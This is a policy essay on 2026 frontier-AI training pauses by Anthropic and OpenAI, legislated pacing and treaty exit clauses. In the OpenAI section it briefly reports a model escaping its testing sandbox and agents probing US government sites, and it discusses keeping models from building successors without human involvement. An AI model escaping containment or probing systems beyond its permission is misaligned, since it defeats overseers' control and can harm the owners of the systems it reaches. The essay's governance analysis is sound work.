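The training delay applies to pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it decided that its next model needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had reached. (Alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend.) *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress by January is not good enough.

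This delay therefore has a review date and a condition, but Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met that standard. The delay is unlikely to last too long because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is more likely to be tempted to resume too early. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, so the company can't end it just by fixing one known fault.

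The delay is also narrower than a full pause, because Anthropic continues its other research. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. This pause resembles the FDA's hold on pig tissue because it depends on one problem that engineers can work on and that the company has a strong commercial reason to solve. But "improve" is vague. A published target, such as how many attacks the filters must withstand, would let outsiders judge whether the company ended the pause at the right time.

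For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this wait an experiment and a small first step towards preventing AI models from building their own successors without human involvement. The fixed end date keeps the wait from becoming permanent, but it also means the wait ends regardless of what Anthropic discovers, unless the company extends it.

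Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer grossly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which is very little time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years. Lifland is less critical. He estimates that using the wait throughout this period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and says it would be good practice for longer waits.

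Amodei also wants a law that makes every leading company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and lets a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. The agency could then respond to bad test results. But the law should also specify what evidence justifies an extension and when the agency must reconsider it. Otherwise the agency could keep extending the wait, as in the renewal example.

### OpenAI's pauses and proposed limits

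OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted training twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes that summer's slowdown to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that a model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it.

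*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the company's second halt, in September. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as new problems emerged. A company can easily adjust a standard like this when it learns something new, but it can also persuade itself that it is confident. The July halt ended before OpenAI announced the September one, so there is little sign so far that such pauses drag on.

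On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of restraint, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary with the same title). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the limits could rise as human abilities and people's confidence in the safeguards grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

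Under this proposal, each limit has a condition for raising it, but the system as a whole has no end date or condition for ending it. That may be reasonable, since its purpose is to keep people in control, which they will presumably always want. Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. He could be right if companies raise each limit as soon as their models are about to reach it. But if nobody can demonstrate adequate safeguards, the current limit becomes a lasting ban on anything more capable.

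OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A number makes it easier to tell when a model has reached a limit. But perplexity doesn't measure whether the safeguards are good enough, so a pause would still need a separate test for when work can resume.

### Pacing by law

Supporters of these measures often call them "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as influencing when developers reach a given level of AI capability, in a country or worldwide. Leicht prefers pacing to a pause because officials could adjust the speed as conditions changed, instead of stopping AI and having to restart it in a worse position. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026).

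A speed limit can also outlast its reason, perhaps less noticeably than a complete halt. Companies would still release somewhat better models each year, so few people would notice what they were missing because of the limit. A speed limit therefore needs a review date as much as a pause does.

A law that lets a regulator impose such limits should also specify how each one ends. Congress could require the regulator to state the reason for each limit, the evidence needed to lift it, and the date it lapses unless renewed.

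### Exit clauses in treaties

The treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in connection with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have unlimited duration. Bostrom points out that they still seem to want humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay. If so, the treaty should include conditions for ending the delay, even if they are very strict.

A right to withdraw from a treaty is a poor substitute for an end condition, which would release every country together once the danger had passed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. A clause like this releases whichever country most wants to build the forbidden technology, while the others remain bound. A treaty's members can also remove its time limit.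 The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

Lifland's preferred plan at least covers what happens if diplomacy fails. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. If the negotiations succeeded, the restrictions would last until researchers knew "with high confidence" how to build such systems safely. Negotiators would still have to turn that purpose into a test and choose who would apply it.

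The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can be updated as the science changes. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years, and member countries can then adjust the controls on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty. Countries have mostly used this power to tighten the rules, but an AI treaty could include a similar procedure to relax a pause. The experts assessing AI would have a harder job, because nobody yet has a measure of its danger comparable to direct measurements of the ozone layer.
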